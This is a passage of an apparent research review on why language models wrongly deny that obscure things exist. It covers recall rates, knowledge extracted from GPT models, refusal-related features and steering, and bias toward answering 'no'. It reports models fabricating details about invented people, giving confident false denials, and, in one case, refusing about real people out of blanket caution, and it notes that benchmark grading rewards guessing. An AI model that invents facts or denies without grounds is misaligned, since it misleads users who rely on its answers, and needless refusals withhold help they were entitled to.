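| 0.95 | 20 | 69.0% | 95.2% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 91.7% | 99.0% |

A flat denial needs a very high r. If 90% of the names are real, a model can be 95% sure that a thing does not exist only if the missing record raises the odds of nonexistence from 1:9 to 19:1. That is a factor of 171, which requires r to be at least 0.994. The model would have to recognise 994 out of every 1,000 real village fairs before it could justifiably say that Ostrey has none.

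The last column shows how a test can make denials look more reliable than they are. If half the names in a test are invented, a model with r = 0.95 is right about 95% of the time when it treats an unfamiliar name as invented. If only a tenth of the names its users ask about are invented, the same model is wrong nearly a third of the time.

Models sometimes claim to recognise invented names. If they do so with probability q, the multiplier becomes (1 − q)/(1 − r). With r = 0.95 and q = 0.2, the multiplier falls from 20 to 16, and the probability of nonexistence falls from 69% to 64%. If q equals r, the multiplier is 1, and failure to recognise a name is not evidence about whether it is real. If q is larger than r, failure to recognise a name makes it slightly more likely to be real. This could happen when the invented names sound familiar and the real ones are very obscure.

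By the same rule, a second model may add little evidence. If two models each have r = 0.5 and their gaps are unrelated, both fail to recognise a real name a quarter of the time, so the multiplier is 4. If they have the same gaps, the multiplier stays at 2. Models trained on similar text are probably closer to this second case.

### Choosing the right value of r

Estimating r is hard because a model that doesn't recognise a name can't look up how famous the thing is. It has to judge from the kind of thing the user describes. Li and Shi's recognition scores suggest a rough range. If used as values of r, the 0.92 for named machine-learning methods gives a multiplier of 12.5, and the 0.12 for Mathematical Olympiad gold medallists gives 1.14. If 90% of names are real, the probability of nonexistence would be about 58% for an unfamiliar method and 11% for an unfamiliar medallist.

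The kind must also be narrow enough. Suppose that 10% of the real festivals that users ask about are famous, with r = 0.99, and the rest are village events, with r = 0.05. The average r is then 0.144, and an unfamiliar festival has about an 11.5% chance of not existing. Someone who thought only of the famous festivals, which usually come to mind first, would wrongly put it at 92%.

Details in the question can change how strongly a missing record suggests that a thing does not exist. A festival that supposedly draws a million visitors a year should have left a great deal of text behind, so a model's failure to recognise it is a good reason to doubt that it exists. The same failure is almost no evidence against the existence of a fair on a village green.

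### "I would have heard of it by now"

*Studies of Inference from Lack of Knowledge* (Gentner and Collins, 1981) examines cases in which people judge a statement false because they would expect to know it if it were true. People make this inference more readily when the event would be important and when they know the subject well. Both are good reasons to expect a high r. A football fan who has never heard of a supposed World Cup winner has much better reason to doubt the claim than someone who has never watched a match.

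In *If That Were True I Would Have Heard about It by Now*, the philosopher Sanford Goldberg (2011) considers how this reasoning depends on other people. People learn most of what they know about current affairs from journalists, colleagues and friends. The silence of these sources counts against a claim only if somebody is in a position to discover the truth and reliably reports such things, enough time has passed for the news to arrive, and it would normally reach the person relying on that silence. The Ostrey fair does not meet most of these conditions, since a model's developer may have collected neither of the two sources that mention it.

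One objection is that people seldom know what their sources leave out. Someone who reads only one newspaper may feel certain that they would have heard of an event, yet not know which events the paper ignores. A defender of the inference could reply that the reader's disbelief is justified as long as the paper reliably covers that subject, even if the reader can't prove that it does. But that doesn't help readers decide when to trust their certainty, because it may be just as strong when the paper's coverage is unreliable.

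A record can also be missing for other reasons. A government may suppress the news, or reporters may consider it too dull to print, which is more likely for an event like a herring fair. A person may also have heard of something and forgotten it. Similarly, language models often fail to recall facts they have encoded. Calderon and colleagues add that making a model larger increases what it encodes but does not necessarily improve its recall. An estimate of r therefore has to be based on what a model can produce when asked, not on what its training text contained.

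Asking a model how much it knows is not a good way to estimate r either. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, asked ChatGPT whether it knew more about Chinese or Canadian entities. It answered that it probably knew more about Chinese ones, because China is better documented. But in a collection of 100 million statements extracted from GPT-4.1, Canadian entities outnumbered Chinese ones by more than three to one.

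### How much of the world do language models cover?

Razniewski and colleagues (2023) listed the coverage of language models as an open problem. In *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT*, Veseli, Razniewski and colleagues (2023) studied how many of Wikidata's gaps GPT-3 could fill. They kept only the answers to which the model assigned a high probability, and paid people to check 800 of the new facts on the web. They estimated that GPT-3 could add 27 million facts, 90% of them correct.

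The model could fill in some kinds of missing fact far more often than others. It could give a confident answer for 49% of the people whose native language was missing, and annotators accepted 82% of those answers. For missing owners, it could do so in 6% of cases, and annotators accepted 24% of the answers. Veseli and colleagues note that GPT-3 did best where the answer can be guessed from a name, so some of the 27 million facts are probably good guesses, like the countries in PopQA. Every subject came from Wikidata, so the study doesn't measure how many real things the model would fail to recognise.

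Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, tried to extract everything a model knows. They asked GPT-4o-mini for every fact it could give about the engineer Vannevar Bush, picked out the named things in its answer, then repeated this for each of those. This produced GPTKB, a knowledge base of 101 million statements about 2.9 million entities. According to *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025), the process could have gone further, but the researchers stopped it ten steps from the start.

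In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked a language model about roughly 5.8 million names. The model returned nothing for half of them, even though every name except the first had come from its own earlier answers. The prompt told it to return an empty list if it didn't know the subject or if the subject wasn't a named entity. Some of the empty lists may have been correct refusals to describe ordinary words. Others were probably for things the model could mention but not describe.

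Some entities in GPTKB do not exist. Web searches confirmed 74% of a sample, and another 9% seemed plausible. Hu and colleagues label the remaining 17% "unverifiable", which is more careful than calling them false. The model appears to have invented some of these by continuing a series, as with characters called "Agent 71" and "Agent 72".

Two later versions used newer models. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) spent $14,000 extracting *GPTKB v1.5* from GPT-4.1. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) used GPT-5.1 for GPTKB 2.0, which they describe in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*. They tried to separate things that share a name, such as the city of Munich and the film *Munich*. They also merged different names for the same thing, which reduced 2.3 million labels to 1.6 million entities.

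The published figures give the share of each version's entities that are also in Wikidata. The last column uses them to estimate coverage, which is the share of Wikidata's entities that the model knows. This rough estimate assumes that Wikidata has 113 million entities.

| Version | Model | Entities | Share also in Wikidata | Resulting share of Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB | GPT-4o-mini | 2.9 million | 37% | about 1% |
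| GPTKB v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 6.1 million | about 43% | about 2% |
| GPTKB 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 1.6 million | 63% | about 1% |

More than a third of Wikidata's entries are research articles, but leaving them out raises the figure for v1.5 only to a little over 3%. All these figures are lower bounds, as *GPTKB Studio* (2026) says of any knowledge extracted this way. The totals also depend on how long the researchers ran the process and how they merged duplicates, so the fall from v1.5 to 2.0 doesn't mean that GPT-5.1 contains information about fewer things than GPT-4.1. The entities that the latest version does include seem accurate. In *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski report that human checkers confirmed 96% of a sample of 200.

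Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows how much of its knowledge a single list can leave out. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times. In 52 of those runs, it gave about 21 statements per run. On average, each distinct statement appeared in only 14 of those 52 runs, so a fact missing from one answer may well appear in the next.

Ghosh and colleagues found similar gaps in v1.5. If one person's record lists a spouse, the spouse's record should list that person in return, but this was true of only 16% of spouse statements. When they asked GPT-4.1 about 100 of the missing statements, it gave the right name 9% of the time, returned nothing 13% of the time and otherwise gave a wrong answer. So a record that lists no spouse is poor evidence that the person never married, since the spouse may be listed elsewhere in the same knowledge base.

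They also found large differences between countries. Americans account for 31.5% of the nationalities in v1.5 but about 4% of the world's population, while Indians account for 3.6% of the nationalities and 18% of the population. These figures suggest that r is lower for people in India, so a model has less reason to deny that an unfamiliar Indian scientist exists than an unfamiliar American one. The figures don't measure coverage, because nobody knows how many people from each country an ideal knowledge base would include.

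Checking the claims models make is difficult for the same reason as checking their denials. Saeed and Razniewski generated about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles with three families of models for *LLMPEDIA* (2026) and compared a sample of the articles' claims with Wikipedia and other websites. The evidence supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted about 1%, and was insufficient to judge the other 30.5%. Under the closed-world assumption, the undecided claims would also have counted as false, so nearly a third of the sample would have been labeled false.

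A model can also fail to recall things that were in its training text. He, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, trained older models directly on 46 million facts from Wikidata. The best model, Llama 2-13B, scored 82 out of 100 on a sample of the same facts. All the models did worse on rare entities than on common ones. Even if a developer could show that the training text mentioned every village fair in the country, a model's failure to recognise a fair would not prove that the fair was invented.

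Giordano and Razniewski have built a test that comes closer to measuring the quantities in the Bayesian rule. They prompt models for all the facts they can give about 10,000 real entities and compare the answers with Wikipedia and other web pages. They also include 100 invented names for which a model should return nothing, such as "International Airport of Andorra" and "iPhone 19 Pro", though the latter may become a real product. The real entities could provide an estimate of r and the invented ones an estimate of q.

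However, the test includes a real entity only if its Wikipedia article has at least 2,000 characters and Wikidata has at least ten statements about it, so any estimate of r from this test would be too high for things that Wikipedia leaves out. For an event as obscure as the Ostrey Herring Fair, r is probably close to zero, so the fact that a model has never heard of it is almost no evidence that it doesn't exist.

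## How a model separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones

Language models are poor at reporting which names they recognise, but their internal activity differs between names they can recall facts about and names they cannot. Researchers have found this difference in several small open models. By changing this activity, they have made models decline to answer questions about famous people and invent facts about unknown ones. It is less certain how much the difference affects answers without this intervention.

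### Finding the signal

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it holds a vector, or list of numbers, for every token, and later layers read this vector and add to it. In Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google with about 2 billion parameters, each vector has 2,304 numbers. These are hard to interpret directly, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates the vector x as a sum

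x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant vector, each d is a fixed direction, and each a is the strength of that direction for the current token. Training penalises the autoencoder both for inaccurate approximations and for using many directions at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any given token. Each direction is called a feature, and it is active when its strength is above zero. Some features are active mainly on text with something recognisable in common, such as statements that a fact is undisclosed.

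In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that track whether a model can recall facts about an entity. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had Gemma 2 complete sentences about their attributes, such as who directed *12 Angry Men*. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. The labels are imperfect because the model can guess an attribute correctly. They also don't show whether an entity exists, since even the "unknown" ones are real.

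The researchers then recorded which features were active on the last token of each name, the first point at which the model has read the whole name. A feature's separation score for unknown entities is

s = (share of unknown entities on which it is active) − (share of known entities on which it is active)

and the score for known entities reverses the subtraction. If a feature is active on 60% of unknown films and 5% of known ones, its score for unknown films is 0.55. Because a feature might work for films but not for cities, Ferrando and colleagues ranked features by their lowest score across the four kinds of entity. They excluded any feature that was active on more than 2% of random tokens.

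In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best feature for known entities was in layer 13 and the best for unknown ones was in layer 15. Scores rose through the early layers and levelled off around layer 9, and the features that worked for all four kinds of entity were in the middle layers. This is probably because the model first has to combine the tokens of a name. "Angry" and "Men" are common words that identify a film only when combined with the right number. The unknown-entity feature was active on altered names such as "20 Angry Men" and "Michael Joordan".

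Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation between the features' activity and the predictability of the token in a large sample of web text, which suggests that the features don't simply respond to words that are hard to predict. They also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoffs, using models that included Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

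| Model | New songs that activated the unknown-entity feature | New songs that activated the known-entity feature |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |

The differences were in the expected direction, but the unknown-entity feature missed nearly half of the new songs in both Gemma models. Some of their titles may have appeared in the training text anyway, for instance as the names of older songs.

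### Raising and lowering the signal

To find out whether these features influence answers, Ferrando and colleagues used steering, which adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's vector while it processes a question:

x_new = x + αd

The number α sets how strongly the model is steered. The researchers steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and counted how often it refused to answer. In these studies, refusing means declining for lack of information, not for safety reasons. On 100 questions about unknown entities, strengthening the unknown-entity feature raised the refusal rate to almost 100%. It also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player.

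Raising the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly. The unsteered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player, but the steered model made up details about him. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers edited the weights so that no part of the model could write in the unknown-entity direction.

Both features were present in the base model, before Google trained it to hold conversations. Chat training therefore seems to have connected refusal to a distinction the model had already learned from ordinary text. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and raising the known-entity feature in Llama did not reduce refusals.

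The features also affect recall. Models move information between tokens with components called attention heads. Some heads in the later layers carry facts from the last token of a name to the place where the answer begins. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one such head promotes the words "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams. These heads attend more strongly to known names than to unknown ones. Raising the unknown-entity feature weakened their attention even when the name was known, and raising the known-entity feature strengthened it.

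If the unknown-entity feature activates by mistake, it could therefore make it harder for the model to retrieve facts stored in its weights. This might help explain why models fail to recall some rare facts they have encoded, although nobody has shown that it does. The evidence also varies by model. The main unknown-entity feature reduced attention significantly more than nine of ten random features did in Gemma 2 2B, but significantly more than only one of ten in Gemma 2 9B.

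### Refusal as the default

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model did not recognise the name. It apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure called that. The researchers broke the model's computation into features and estimated how strongly each one raised or lowered the activity of the others.

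One group of features promoted replies such as "I apologize" and was active by default whenever a user asked the model something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened this group. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activated features for known entities and known answers. These suppressed the default group, and the model replied "Basketball". On this account, a model can refuse even when no feature for unfamiliar names is active, because it refuses by default unless other features suppress the refusal.

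Strengthening the known-answer features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening them in the Jordan question sometimes produced an uncertain-sounding reply, but strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse to answer about Jordan. Most interventions also had to be much larger than the features' ordinary activity, and the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

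### Does the signal cause ordinary refusals?

Large interventions can change a model's behaviour in ways that have little to do with how it normally works. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this with the two features from Gemma 2 2B. They confirmed that the features distinguish known from unknown entities and that steering has a strong effect. Raising the unknown-entity feature increased refusals on 400 questions from 33% to 79%.

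That push took the feature far beyond any value it reached on its own. When Che and Li set it to a high but natural value, refusals rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. They then paired 148 questions about known entities with similar questions about unknown entities. The model's refusal rate was 27.7 points higher for the unknown ones. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value from each unknown question into its partner reproduced 12% of that difference, and copying the known-entity feature's value reproduced 5%. Neither effect was clearly different from zero.

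Because a single feature may be too narrow a measure of familiarity, Che and Li also tested a broader direction, the average difference between the model's vectors for known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value along this direction reproduced 89% of the difference in refusals, but removing it eliminated only 7%. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 27% and 61%. The Llama result may occur because other parts of the model carry the same information and compensate when it is removed from one place. The experiments support a link between familiarity and refusal but make it unlikely that a single feature turns refusal on or off.

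A model can also distinguish invented names from real ones and still answer questions about the invented ones. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B about 50 invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a simple classifier using the model's vectors could separate the two groups perfectly. Yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

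Galeone and colleagues compared a direction that separates invented names from real ones with a direction that promotes words typical of a refusal. The cosine of the angle between them was 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, so a change along one has little effect along the other. A second way of measuring the separating direction gave a cosine of −0.06, and pushing the model along that direction reduced refusals. The cosine was similarly small in Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, but Llama refused all the questions about invented things and Qwen refused about 40%, so the angle does not predict how often a model refuses.

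Many of the invented names looked invented, which makes the perfect separation less impressive. The size of a name's input vector, before any processing by the model, was enough to classify 83% of the names correctly. One attention head also distinguished common real entities from obscure ones almost perfectly, which is better evidence that it measures familiarity.

Refusal and recall were also separable in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found that pushing the model's vectors towards refusal changed the opening words of most wrong answers, but only about a third of the replies became genuine refusals. Forcing the model to begin with the new opening words, without changing its vectors, produced about the same proportion. Pushing the vectors in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers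 and left correct answers unchanged.

### How closely the signal follows popularity

If training on more text about an entity makes its name more familiar, the signal should rise gradually with popularity. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested this with 1,200 Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, divided into ten bands by Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented names. For each of twelve models, a classifier scored the name's familiarity from the vector at the end of the question.

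Real names scored higher than invented ones in all four model families. Among real names, the average correlation between score and page views was between 0.28 and 0.57 for models trained or further trained on Polish text, and at most 0.11 for the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models.

Two of the Polish models can be compared with their own versions from before the extra training. The extra Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. This is good evidence that training text shapes the signal, although Brzezinka measured popularity by page views rather than by mentions in the training data.

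Brzezinka collected 1,600 answers from the largest model in each family. Three of the four models never refused, even though their vectors clearly distinguished real from invented names. The fourth, Gemma 4 12B, refused about 44% of the time for real entities and 62% for invented ones. It refused more than half the time for real people but only 3% of the time for cities. Brzezinka attributes this to a policy of caution about biographies, which would come from the developer's training.

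Steering also worked in this newer model. Pushing it towards unfamiliarity raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%, while pushing it towards familiarity reduced refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero. The model then wrote fluent biographies of people it had previously declined to describe. These pushes were artificial too, so they don't show that the signal causes the model's ordinary refusals.

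### When a familiar name has nothing behind it

A model may recognise a name but be unable to answer a question about it. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. Some known-entity and known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name, and they inhibited the default refusal. When the researchers suppressed these features, the "can't answer" features became more active. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model said it could not confidently name a paper.

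A model may also answer questions about an invented name if the name looks plausible. In a harder test by Galeone and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B refused 40% of questions about obviously invented names, such as "Karvistan", but only 13% of those about plausible ones, such as the "Treaty of Valmora". When the model does not refuse, it probably fabricates an answer, but refusal rates do not show whether the internal signal failed or the model failed to act on it.

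### When a real name is too rare

The opposite mistake, failing to recognise a real person, is closer to a false denial. Ferrando and colleagues give the example of Leo Barnhorst, a basketball player whom Gemma 2 2B did not recognise. Without steering, the model made up an answer, saying that he was born in Berlin. As they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, it first said that it had no access to such information, and then that it couldn't find any information about a player with that name. When they strengthened the feature further, it called him a professional soccer player.

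Gemma 4 12B often refused without steering. In Brzezinka's smaller test, with 42 athletes in each group, it refused 81% of questions about real but obscure athletes and 64% of those about invented ones. The groups are too small to show that the model refuses more often for obscure athletes, but the results give no evidence that it refuses more often for invented ones.

In Brzezinka's larger dataset, the model refused about 1.4 times as often for invented names as for real ones. If 90% of the names users ask about are real, then by Bayes' rule a refusal raises the probability that a name is invented from 10% to only about 13%. This model's refusals are therefore very weak evidence that something does not exist.

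An entity can also be familiar under one name and unfamiliar under another. Che and Li asked Gemma 2 2B about the same entities by common names and by rare aliases, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation, BFP4F. Accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common names. Copying the model's whole vector for the common name into the question with the alias recovered nearly all of that gain, but copying only the known-entity feature recovered none of it.

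In other cases, a rare name has no effect on refusal. Qwen3-1.7B refused none of Kazei's 153 questions about obscure older facts, although it got about two-thirds of them wrong. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its knowledge cutoff, and nearly all of those questions named a year. The date in the question, rather than a lack of knowledge, seems to have triggered the refusals.

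### Recall is not a belief about existence

None of these results shows that a model represents whether something exists. Ferrando and colleagues' labels record whether the model could recall facts, and they counted refusals by looking for stock phrases of abstention, such as a statement that the model has no access to real-time information. Che and Li used a broader category that included expressions of uncertainty and claims that an entity is invalid, so their totals do not show how many replies were denials.

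Ferrando and colleagues came closest to asking about existence directly when they asked Gemma 2 about various names, using questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no". The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities. Raising the unknown-entity feature on known names moved it towards "no", and raising the known-entity feature on unknown names moved it slightly further towards "yes". But a "no" here would mean only that the model does not know the player, so the experiment does not show whether raising the unknown-entity feature would make a model deny that a famous person exists.

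## How missing knowledge turns into the answer "no"

If a language model has learned nothing about the Ostrey Herring Fair, it has no basis for saying whether the fair exists. Yet several models tend to answer "no" to yes/no questions when they lack the relevant knowledge, a tendency researchers call negative bias. This bias depends heavily on the form of the question, and it can shrink a good deal when the model can answer that it doesn't know.

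### The same question in two forms

*A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2025) tested GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. It used seven question sets, mostly on general knowledge.

Song and colleagues first sorted the questions by whether each model's knowledge was correct, incorrect or absent. In four of the collections, the model had to give a short answer, or write "Unanswerable" if it lacked the knowledge. In the other three, it chose between a statement, the statement's negation and "I don't know". Because the order of options can affect the choice, they shuffled the options three times and kept only the questions that the model answered consistently.

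They then put every question in two forms. One asked for "yes" or "no", as in "Does the Ostrey Herring Fair take place in September?" The other offered a choice between two statements with the same meanings, such as "The fair takes place in September" and "The fair does not take place in September". For each form they calculated

Δ = (accuracy when the right answer is "no") − (accuracy when the right answer is "yes")

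A model that always says "no" has a Δ of 1, and one that always says "yes" has a Δ of −1. The negative bias score compares the two forms:

negative bias score = 0.5 × (Δ for yes/no − Δ for multiple choice)

The subtraction removes any lean towards the negative answer that appears in both forms, so the score measures only what the yes/no form adds.

For example, GPT-4o lacked the knowledge needed for 1,030 questions from MuSiQue, whose questions each require several facts. The accuracies below are estimates calculated from the published Δ values and F1 scores, another measure of accuracy.

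| Form of question | Accuracy when the answer is "yes" | Accuracy when the answer is "no" | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | about 37% | about 81% | 0.445 |
| Choice between statements | about 69% | about 66% | −0.033 |

The score is 0.5 × (0.445 + 0.033), or about 0.24. GPT-4o recognised more than two-thirds of the true statements when it chose between statements, but only a little over a third when it had to answer "yes" or "no".

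Knowledge was absent in 28 cases, one for each combination of four models and seven collections. Song and colleagues report a positive score in 85.7% of them, or 24, but the Δ values in their table give 23. Four of the five exceptions in the table come from Mistral.

"Absent" here means that the model answered that it didn't know. GPT-4o still chose the right statement about two-thirds of the time on the MuSiQue questions. It either had more knowledge than its answers showed or could spot the wrong answers, which Song and colleagues had generated with GPT-4o. The questions are also about facts in general and rarely about whether something exists, so applying the result to false denials is an inference, though a fairly natural one for questions like "Does this paper exist?"

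### Context, an "I don't know" option and reasoning

Song and colleagues repeated the test with three changes to the prompt. They added a passage with the relevant information, allowed the model to answer "Unanswerable", or told it to reason step by step first (chain-of-thought prompting). The table gives negative bias scores calculated from their average Δ values across the seven collections.

| Model | Correct knowledge | Absent knowledge | Absent, with context | Absent, with "I don't know" option | Absent, with chain of thought |
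|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.08 | −0.04 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.08 |

Context and the "I don't know" option greatly reduced the bias in the three models that showed it, while chain of thought tended to increase it. In one example, GPT-4o correctly answered "yes" when asked whether the author of *Elizabeth and After* attended the University of Toronto. When it reasoned first, it correctly identified the author as Matt Cohen but wrote that there was "no widely available information indicating that he attended" and answered "no". It had treated its failure to recall a fact as evidence that the fact was false, which is the closed-world assumption.

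This seems to conflict with Calderon and colleagues' finding that thinking helps models recall rare facts. But their questions asked for a name or another detail, so a model that recalled nothing could not default to "no". They also found the largest gains in models built for thinking, while Song and colleagues only added an instruction to the prompt.

The results with an "I don't know" option suggest that the models gave many of their "no" answers in place of "I don't know". On questions where the model lacked the relevant knowledge and the right answer was "yes", adding the option changed 62% of GPT-4o's "no" answers to "I don't know", but only 34% of its "yes" answers. For Qwen, the figures were 94% and 30%.

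The "Unanswerable" option also replaces some correct answers. When Qwen had the right knowledge and had correctly answered "no", it switched to "Unanswerable" 60% of the time, compared with 25% for Llama, 10% for Mistral and 7% for GPT-4o. All four models lost fewer than 10% of their correct "yes" answers. The option therefore looks worthwhile for GPT-4o, but a checker using Qwen would abstain on many claims that it could have correctly rejected.

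Older models also used such an option unevenly. In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) asked a version of GPT-3.5 to name celebrities' parents, and then to name a child of each parent, a less common kind of question. The model reported uncertainty on 23% of the first kind and 56% of the second. But it got only 13% of the second kind right, so many of its confident answers were still wrong.

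### Is the model drawn to the word or to the verdict?

Song and colleagues think the bias is mainly towards the word "no". They found further evidence with a third question format, in which the model chose between "(A) Yes" and "(B) No" and did not have to produce the word itself. This format usually reduced the bias towards negative answers in every model except Mistral.

If they are right, a one-word "no" is weak evidence that a model represents a thing as nonexistent, because the same model might still choose "The fair exists" over "The fair does not exist." But a preference for the word "no" can't explain every denial. When Qwen lacked the knowledge, it also leaned towards the negative statement in the multiple-choice form, with an average Δ of 0.26. The preference also doesn't explain denials in full sentences, such as the claim that copper horse armor is not a recognized item in *Minecraft*.

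Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, reaches a similar conclusion to Song and colleagues from questions about legal texts. Five models first chose between two labels, such as "valid" and "void". Braun then asked them whether they agreed that a clause was valid, and separately whether they disagreed. In English, every model answered "no" to the agreement question more often than it had chosen "void". All but one also answered "no" to the disagreement question, where "no" means that the clause is valid, more often than they had chosen "valid". Braun concludes that the models tend to answer "no" whatever it means. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

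The answers to the second question, "Do you disagree?", could instead reflect a tendency to reject the claim. A consistent model would say "no" to this question as often as it had chosen the first label. GPT-4o chose the first label 2,129 times in English but said "no" only 1,476 times, and the other four models fell short by even more. By this comparison, the models said "yes" too often, which would fit a tendency to reject the claim better than a preference for the word "no". The models may also have just misread an awkward question.

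*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates a preference for the word "yes" or "no" from a preference for the verdict it expresses. The study tested ten recent models on 20 moral dilemmas, reversing the question, changing the order of the options and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible pull, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a pull of 0.70 towards the word "no" but almost none towards rejecting a proposal. GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning turned off had almost no preference for either word, but a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, whatever its label. A model can therefore prefer a word without preferring the verdict, though the balance between the two preferences varies by model.

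Huang also asked the models to state their decisions in their own words and had a second model classify them. Two families of classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored. A citation checker could likewise write a sentence describing what it found, and a second program could turn that sentence into a label. But the study used moral dilemmas, which have no missing facts, so it doesn't show whether this would reduce false denials.

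### Do newer models still lean towards "no"?

The models Song and colleagues tested date from 2024, and later results are mixed. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models logic questions, such as whether "probably" implies "might", with reasoning turned off where possible. About half of the models did better when the right answer was "no", and the rest when it was "yes". Claude Opus 4.7 was 25 percentage points more accurate on the "no" questions and GPT-5.4-mini 34 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 10 points more accurate on the "yes" questions.

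In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) found a moderate lean towards "no" in 12 open models on questions about arithmetic, reading and everyday knowledge. The lean was usually smaller in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. To correct it, they averaged the log probability that a model gave to each answer over 100 questions, half of them with the correct answer "yes", and subtracted these averages from the model's log probabilities before choosing an answer to any other question. For the basic version of Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on a set of reading questions from 59% to about 88%. But a correction calculated on one set of questions worked on another in only 22% of cases, so a developer would have to recalculate it for each use.

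These studies show that current models can still be biased towards one answer for reasons unrelated to the content of the question. They did not sort questions by the models' knowledge, so they do not test Song and colleagues' main finding that the bias towards "no" grows when knowledge is missing.

### How grading rewards guessing

A model that always abstained when it lacked knowledge would never make a false denial. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why models guess instead. It begins with the task of judging whether a given response is valid, which is simpler than writing one. Half the examples are valid responses from the training text and half are random errors.

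Any pretrained model can serve as a judge. It counts a response as valid if it gives that response a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If it misjudges many errors as valid, it must be giving them a substantial share of its probability, so it will sometimes write them. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid responses and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is around the threshold. Pretraining tends to keep δ small.

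The bound is informative when a question has many possible wrong answers. A question about someone's birthday has 364, and the person's name gives no clue to the date. In a simplified model of such facts, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. This result links rarity to fabricated answers, but it doesn't directly explain why a model would deny that an entity exists.

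The question "Does the Ostrey Herring Fair exist?" has only one wrong answer, so |V|/|E| is at least 1 and the bound is uninformative. A separate theorem covers multiple-choice questions without an option to abstain. With two choices, the error rate is at least the lowest misjudgement rate that any model of the same kind could achieve. If real and invented fairs are equally common in a test and nothing distinguishes their names, a model will be wrong about half the time. The theorem does not predict whether the model's errors will be false denials or false acceptances.

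Training after pretraining could teach the model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks discourage this. Nine of the ten they reviewed give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scheme a guess can only help. If p is the probability that a thing does not exist, the expected scores are

- p for "no"
- 1 − p for "yes"
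- 0 for "I don't know"

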